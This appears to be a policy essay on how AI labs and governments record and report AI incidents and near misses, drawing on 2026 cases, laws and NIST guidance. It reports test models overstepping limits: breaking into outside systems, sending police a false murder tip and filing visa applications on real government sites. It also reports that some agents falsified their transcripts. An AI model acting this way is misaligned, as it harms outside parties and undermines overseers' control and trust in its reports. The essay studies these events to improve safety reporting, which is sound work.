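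The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the company's account of the instructions. They barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving personal data or sending anything destructive, but did not forbid it to submit forms. Whoever wrote the list apparently did not foresee that harmless-looking example text on a form could be a false statement to the police. A person with the same list would probably have known better, so the model was at fault too. But software that blocks all submissions would not depend on anyone foreseeing such cases, as a longer list would.

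Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia*. Most of the delay came before discovery, when nobody was looking for this kind of event. But Anthropic then took nine days to tell the police, longer than the three days it took in July to begin notifying the organisations its models had broken into.

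Anthropic's models also submitted 20 US visa applications through the State Department's website. All were incomplete, and the department did not process them. HuffPost's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) date one application to May 2026 and the other 19 to August 2026. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) puts the 19 in August 2025. If August 2026 is right, the models submitted the 19 after Anthropic had published its July report. By then the company had tightened its security tests but had not applied the lesson to its everyday web tests.

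In a case that may be one of these, a model could not open a practice version of a government form, so it found the real website and submitted the form there. After the October findings, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. US officials responded by demanding that companies promptly report incidents and repair the damage.

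### Near misses, accidents and a hazard

The events differ in what, if anything, prevented harm:

| Event | What prevented harm | Kind of event |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's four security test incidents | Nothing, though the research model stopped before doing more | Accidents |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | Nothing | Accident |
| OpenAI agents reach the internet in May | Apparently luck | Near miss |
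| Models use sandbox flaws in Anthropic's internal tests | The flaws did not lead to a break-in outside the sandbox | Near misses |
| False police tip | The site's spam filter | Near miss |
| Visa applications | They were incomplete, and nobody processed them | Near misses |

Other events are harder to classify. OpenAI has disclosed that its agents made unplanned contact with the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. The research group Transluce recorded a failed attempt to attack the Education Department's site, apparently by agents linked to OpenAI. According to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, that would be another near miss.

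Anthropic described its October cases as having "minimal real-world impact", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. That accurately describes the outcome but not the danger. A police spam filter caught the fake tip, and officials have not explained why. It may have been because the model left the name and contact fields empty. If the model had also invented a name and telephone number, detectives might have spent days looking for a witness who did not exist.

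The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic found a gap in the safeguards on the platforms where contractors talk to its models. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk. But it also concluded that similar problems it did not know about were now more likely to exist, and it raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low".

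## What AI incident records capture, and how near misses could be added

Most of what outsiders know about the AI testing incidents of 2026 comes from accounts that the companies involved chose to publish. Public databases of AI incidents draw mainly on news reports, and reporting laws apply mostly after serious harm. So other companies are unlikely to hear of a near miss, and if they do, they may not learn how people had been using the safeguard involved before it happened.

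### Public databases

In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) recalls starting the AI Incident Database in late 2018 because companies kept repeating the same mistakes with AI and had no shared record of them. Anyone can submit an incident, usually with links to news reports, and editors decide whether to include it. The database accepts alleged harms and near-harms to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part, so near misses count. It holds well over 1,000 incidents.

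The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a monitor in 2023 that automatically searches the web for media reports of AI incidents and classifies them, as Wei and Heim explain in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The OECD separates incidents, which caused harm, from hazards, which could plausibly have caused harm. Most near misses would count as hazards.

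Neither collection can include an event until somebody makes it public, and people seldom do that for a near miss. The deletion of Jason Lemkin's database became news because he wrote about it online. A developer who notices a dangerous command in an approval prompt and refuses it has little reason to publicize it.

The databases also cover safeguards and operator practice only as far as the news reports do, and their entries can omit details from those reports. The OECD's entry on Lemkin's database, for example, omits the successful rollback. Wei and Heim conclude that independent databases often lack the information needed for safety learning. They add that most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society, not from the companies that know most about the causes of incidents. Eight of the nine safety-critical industries they examined have reporting systems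 besides independent databases.

### Reporting laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They have 15 days, or 24 hours in urgent cases, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

Near misses rarely qualify as critical safety incidents under the law. It lists four kinds, and three of them require actual harm, such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth covers a model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. The threshold for a catastrophe is fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damages, according to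 the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. The false police tip and the visa applications would fall far below it.

A report must include the date of the event, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The developer does not have to explain which safeguard failed or how staff had been using it.

Other companies may not learn much from these reports, because the statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, exempts them from California's Public Records Act. CalMatters (2025) reports that state legislators and the governor can receive them, possibly with trade secrets removed. The Office of Emergency Services must also write an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

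New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the same day and builds on California's law. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The shorter deadline brings in reports sooner but does not expand which events must be reported, so most near misses will probably stay outside this law too.

The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by its result. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists these results:

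- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A near miss does not count, because an incident or malfunction has to lead directly or indirectly to one of these outcomes. Companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as those used in policing or employment, must report these incidents to national authorities within 15 days. The limit is 10 days if someone died and 2 days if critical infrastructure was seriously disrupted, according to Freshfields. The company must also investigate and take corrective action. A good investigation could show how people had been using a safeguard, but it would take place only after harm had occurred.

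This duty may have little practical effect for some time. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed its rules on high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in certain products. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the European Commission. The Commission has drafted a reporting template for high-risk systems and wants its approach to fit the OECD's, so it could add near misses by borrowing the OECD's hazard category.

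### Why companies and governments share little

McGregor hoped that companies and governments would build a shared pool of incident data. Eight years later they mostly have not, which McGregor attributes mainly to liability. Someone who sues for damages in an American court has to establish harm, and an incident record is a written account of harm. The plaintiff's lawyers can demand it during discovery, when each side hands over relevant documents. An honest record that traces the cause is the most useful kind for both engineers and plaintiffs.

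The risk has been growing. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, when about 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending. McGregor sees this as a sign that courts may start to treat AI systems as products that can be defective. Many companies still keep complaints, bug reports and lists of model flaws, which serve some of the same purposes without describing anything as harm.

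If an accident happens, the record of an earlier near miss can prove that the company knew about the danger. A plaintiff's lawyer could use the memo that Bert Dunn wrote at Babcock & Wilcox a year before Three Mile Island in this way. Near misses should otherwise be safer to record than accidents, because nobody can sue over an injury that did not happen.

Companies sometimes disclose incidents despite the risk of liability. Anthropic published its models' false police tip and visa applications, although neither had done much harm. But it began searching its records only after OpenAI disclosed a break-in, and a company that never searches has no findings to disclose or hand over in court.

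In McGregor's view, data on harmful products is more contentious than data on software security flaws because it can increase the liability of powerful companies. Governments have collected data on security flaws for decades, and companies broadly accept this because it helps them defend themselves. No government has a similar tradition of tracking harm from software.

McGregor therefore advises governments to begin with AI security incidents, label them clearly as such, and broaden the collection later. That is politically realistic, but it would leave out most of the near misses that reveal operator practice, because they involve no attacker. Examples include a developer approving a command without reading it, or a model sending the police a false tip.

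McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing liability. This could make each company's own products safer, but it would not pass the lessons on to other companies. United's pilots learned about the approach to Dulles in this way in 1974, while TWA's did not.

### The American guidance of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published guidance that explicitly covers near misses. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents on long tasks with little supervision. "Super intelligence" here means AI.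 A recent executive order told agencies to use the term, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.

The agencies define a *control incident* as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These measures, whether explicit or implicit, define the task or keep people in charge of it. A *control near-miss* is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

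These definitions measure how close an event came to a loss of control, while near misses in aviation and nuclear power are usually measured by how close they came to harm. The same event can therefore have two different labels. The agencies have not classified the events below, but their definitions suggest these answers:

| Event | Judged by harm | Judged by loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Accident | Control incident |
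| A model sends the police a false tip, which a spam filter catches | Near miss | Control incident |
| A classifier stops an agent that is about to delete training jobs | Near miss | Control near-miss |
| A test machine has an internet connection that no model uses | Hazard | Possibly a control near-miss |
| Hidden text on a web page leads an agent to delete a customer's files | Accident | Neither |

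Judging an event by loss of control has the advantage that a harmless outcome cannot make the event look minor. The word "implicit" also matters, because nobody had forbidden Anthropic's model to submit forms, but its operator plainly did not want it to send false statements to the police. The disadvantage is that a company's count of control near-misses will not be comparable with a count of near misses in the ordinary sense.

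The last row of the table follows from how the agencies define "uninstructed". An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent will read, therefore counts as instruction, as does a backdoor deliberately built into a model. This separates attacks from cases where the agent departed from its task without outside direction. But the same safeguard may fail in both kinds of event, so someone trying to improve a sandbox would want to study them together.

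The definition is unclear about approval prompts. Suppose an agent proposes to delete a database and a developer approves without reading the request. The agent had permission, but nobody had directed it to delete anything. Companies could reasonably decide that this meets the definition or that it doesn't, and the choice could affect many events, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands.

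### Where the reports go

According to the reporting practices summarised in National Law Review (2026), developers should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those who were not its final target, and share timelines and transcripts with the people responding to the incident. Developers should also meet any legal duty to report, including to CISA and the police. They can then voluntarily send information about control incidents and near misses to a specialist centre at NIST and another at the NSA. These reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, not only on which systems it compromised.

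Other practices would produce better records. The agencies advise developers to preserve the actions and tool calls that a safeguard rejected, as far as an investigation needs them. These are often the only trace of a near miss. Before restarting an agent, developers should also verify that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. Closed cases in other industries often lack this final check.

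The guidance is voluntary. National Law Review expects it to become a benchmark for reasonable conduct, which would give companies a reason to follow it. But it also notes that the guidance doesn't address legal privilege, the protection that keeps certain communications with lawyers out of court. A company that follows the guidance will have more detailed records for a plaintiff to demand, so the guidance doesn't solve McGregor's main problem.

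A mandatory reporting system for cyber incidents is still pending. CISA's rule would generally require operators of critical infrastructure to report incidents within 72 hours. It was awaiting White House approval on 11 November, four years after Congress passed the law behind it, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026).

### Laboratories and everyone else

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief operating officer of Mitiga, a security company, objects that the guidance serves AI laboratories more than the organisations their agents affect. The article counts roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026. About half reached an outside party, and none of those parties was training or testing an agent at the time.

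The objection is partly right. The guidance offers little help to a hospital or a city government that wants to find out what somebody else's agent did on its website. But it does tell laboratories to notify affected parties and set up channels for hearing from them, and it states that the practices may also apply to deployers, meaning organisations that use agents in their own work.

Late notification makes this harder. According to TechRadar, OpenAI told Australia about a breach of a government system after 84 days, and Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies. Many organisations keep their logs for 90 days. On that schedule, the Australian officials would have had six days left to save the earliest evidence, and the three companies might already have lost theirs.

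TechRadar's best suggestion is that deployers publish their own near misses. A laboratory can see which commands its agent sent, but often only the receiving organisation can see what those commands did. The article also sensibly recommends that organisations track the accounts and passwords their agents use, though its author's company sells security services and may benefit from such advice.

NIST has acknowledged the gap. It plans to clarify the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users, according to *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), its notice about a meeting of more than 400 participants. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST may also add a part on harm from misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions to its general incident guidance.

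### Choosing a design

Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe a reporting system by seven choices. Applied to the American and European rules and to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), these choices look roughly like this:

| Choice | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | US guidance | NASA's ASRS |
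|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Tracking severe events | Early detection and accountability | Mainly learning | Learning |
| Who reports to whom | Developers and the public, to a state office | Providers, to national authorities | Developers, to affected parties and federal agencies | People in aviation, to NASA |
| Type of event | Safety | Safety and rights | Loss of control | Safety |
| How far the event went | Nearly always harm | Harm | Loss of control or close to it | Mostly hazards and near misses |
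| Enforcement | Mandatory for developers | Mandatory | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Who knows the reporter | The state | The authority | The agencies | NASA, until it removes the name |
| What follows | Annual report | Investigation and correction | Information sharing | Alerts and a public database |

The choice of goal affects most of the other design choices. Wei and Heim find that systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, because people will not volunteer information to an agency that may fine them for it. They suggest that policymakers may need separate systems for the two goals. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, similarly distinguishes the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among companies, researchers and governments from formal notification of an authority. Near misses fit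 the continuing exchange better, since there are many of them and each matters mainly as part of a pattern.

A reporting system also needs reports from enough people. One study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that the FAA's reporting systems captured 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Most reports came from one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% from other sources. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, such as pilots, technicians and flight attendants. Similarly, AI developers, outside testers, deployers and affected organisations may each need their own channel.

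In June 2026, members of the US House of Representatives introduced H.R. 9333, a bill that would define the whole range of terms, from vulnerabilities and hazards to accidents. According to McGregor, the bill starts with voluntary measures and is meant to open a path to federal incident reporting. Common definitions would help because the OECD, California and the October guidance categorize events differently. Definitions alone would not give a company a reason to report.

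### Would NASA's system work for AI?

ASRS depends on a recipient that pilots trust and on a regulator's promise to limit their punishment. AI has no ready equivalent of either.

The specialist centre at NIST is the closest thing to a neutral recipient for reports, since NIST writes standards and does not issue fines. But the guidance pairs it with a centre at the NSA, and some engineers may not want to confide in an intelligence agency. The AI Incident Database is independent of both industry and government, but it cannot promise legal protection. METR has investigated incidents at AI companies, though it needs their permission. It might work better for the government to pay an independent body to receive the reports, remove the names and publish what it learns, which NIST could then read.

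AI engineers, unlike pilots, have no licence to lose and are more likely to fear for their jobs. SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers, but only where the potential harm is catastrophic. The Institute for Law & AI notes that outside evaluators get no protection from retaliation. This gap is serious because an outside firm built the test environment behind three of Anthropic's incidents, and such a firm's staff may be the first to notice an unintended internet connection.

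Companies would mainly want protection from lawsuits. Since 2005, a US federal law has kept hospitals' reports to approved safety organisations out of most court cases, while leaving patients' medical records available as evidence. A similar law for AI could protect a company's near-miss report and its internal analysis, but not the transcripts, logs and other original records of the event.

Confidentiality would be harder to maintain in AI than in aviation. Thousands of pilots fly the same type of aircraft, so a report without names seldom identifies its author. Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, so a description of an unusual test could reveal which company ran it. The recipient could delay publication or combine several similar events, but either would make the report less useful. An engineer's name is easier to hide than a company's, so the system should promise to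 protect individuals first.

Confidentiality can shield companies from accountability if it covers too much. A reporting system for AI should exclude accidents and crimes from its protection, as the FAA does for pilots. It should also keep mandatory reporting of harm in place and publish whether companies fixed the problems they reported. California's arrangement provides less accountability because it closes individual reports to the public and, unlike the pilots' system, offers no searchable database in return.

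### A record for near misses

A useful record would let a reader compare what the designers of a safeguard assumed with what people did. Eight fields would be enough. Filled in for the false tip to the Philadelphia police, they would look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Safeguard | A written list of actions the model must not take; no technical block on submitting forms |
| Assumption about people | The author of the list would foresee the harmful actions, and reviewers would notice any that got through (inferred) |
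| Actual practice | The list covered logins, purchases and personal data, but not forms; nobody was searching ordinary tests for such events |
| What stopped the harm | The police site's spam filter, which was not part of Anthropic's safeguards |
| Detection delay | 72 days, plus 9 more before the police heard |
| Exposure | Unknown: the number of runs in which the model could have submitted a form on a real website |
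| Model version | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Fix and check | Live internet access switched off for internal tests until monitoring reliably catches such behaviour; no result published |

The assumption about people is the field most often missing from ordinary incident records and the hardest for outsiders to fill in. Anthropic's staff may have known that the list was incomplete and relied on something else. The company could find out by asking whoever wrote the list.

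No single organisation could complete the record. Anthropic has the transcript, but only the police or their website's supplier can find out why the filter rejected the tip.

The missing exposure data is just as important because, combined with the detection delay, it would show how much could have gone wrong before anyone noticed. If a company runs 1,000 similar tasks a day, a 72-day delay allows 72,000 more runs with the same weakness.

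Software could fill in the model version, the delay and the exposure automatically if companies log them. People would have to write the entries on assumptions and practice, so companies would need to choose which events get a full record. At the false alarm rate of Anthropic's classifier (0.4%), a service handling 10 million harmless actions a day would produce 40,000 false alarms a day, more than staff could investigate. Companies should count the blocks automatically and write a full record only when several safeguards have failed, or when luck or an outsider prevented the harm. They should also investigate a sample of the rest, in case people have stopped using a safeguard and the count doesn't show it.

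Companies could adopt this format without waiting for a law. They could attach it to the voluntary reports they can make under the October guidance, and the AI Incident Database could add the same fields for the near misses it already accepts. Most entries would be incomplete at first, but where exposure or checking is marked "unknown", the next investigator would know what to ask for.

### What transfers poorly

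An airline may fly the same type of aircraft for decades, so a lesson from one flight applies to many later ones. AI companies replace their models much faster, so an annual summary like California's will often describe models that few people still use. AI incidents are also hard to reproduce, because a system may respond differently under similar conditions. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at the NIST workshop made this point.

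Safeguards change more slowly than models. Approval prompts, sandboxes and lists of forbidden actions have outlasted several generations of models, and so have people's habits in using them. Those who maintain collections of near misses should therefore group them by safeguard first, then by model. The developer of a new model can replay old transcripts to see whether the same weakness remains.

Exposure is also less clear than in aviation. A flight is a natural unit, but an AI run may be a single answer or several days of work by an agent. Suppose that two companies each report five unauthorised uses of the internet. The first had a million runs, of which 1% could reach the internet, and the second had 100,000 runs that all could:

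| | Events | All runs | Rate | Runs with internet access | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First company | 5 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Second company | 5 | 100,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 100,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

The first company looks ten times as safe if an analyst counts all runs. Counting only the runs in which the event could have happened makes it look ten times as dangerous instead. This second rate is a better measure of how well the safeguard works, but it still gives a ten-second run the same weight as a ten-hour one.

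Aircraft also do not tamper with their flight recorders, whereas some of OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their transcripts.

The harm from AI may be spread too widely for a reporting system modelled on aviation's. Wei and Heim suggest pesticides are a useful comparison, because they can injure farm workers, neighbours and people who eat the crop. Doctors, poison control centres, laboratories and several government agencies report or share data about pesticides. Someone harmed by an AI system may similarly go to a doctor, a bank or the police, who may not know that AI was involved.

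Deliberate misuse is the hardest case, partly because publishing a near miss can help attackers. A fraudster who reads how a safeguard nearly failed may use the same method, whereas pilots and controllers almost always want the flight to land safely and can use a published near miss to avoid the next one. Attackers also change their methods when a safeguard improves, so a rising number of blocked attempts can mean more attackers, better detection or both. To avoid helping attackers, security researchers usually report a flaw privately to the software's maker and publish the details once a fix is ready. AI companies could do the same with near misses that involve an attacker, and share the others sooner.
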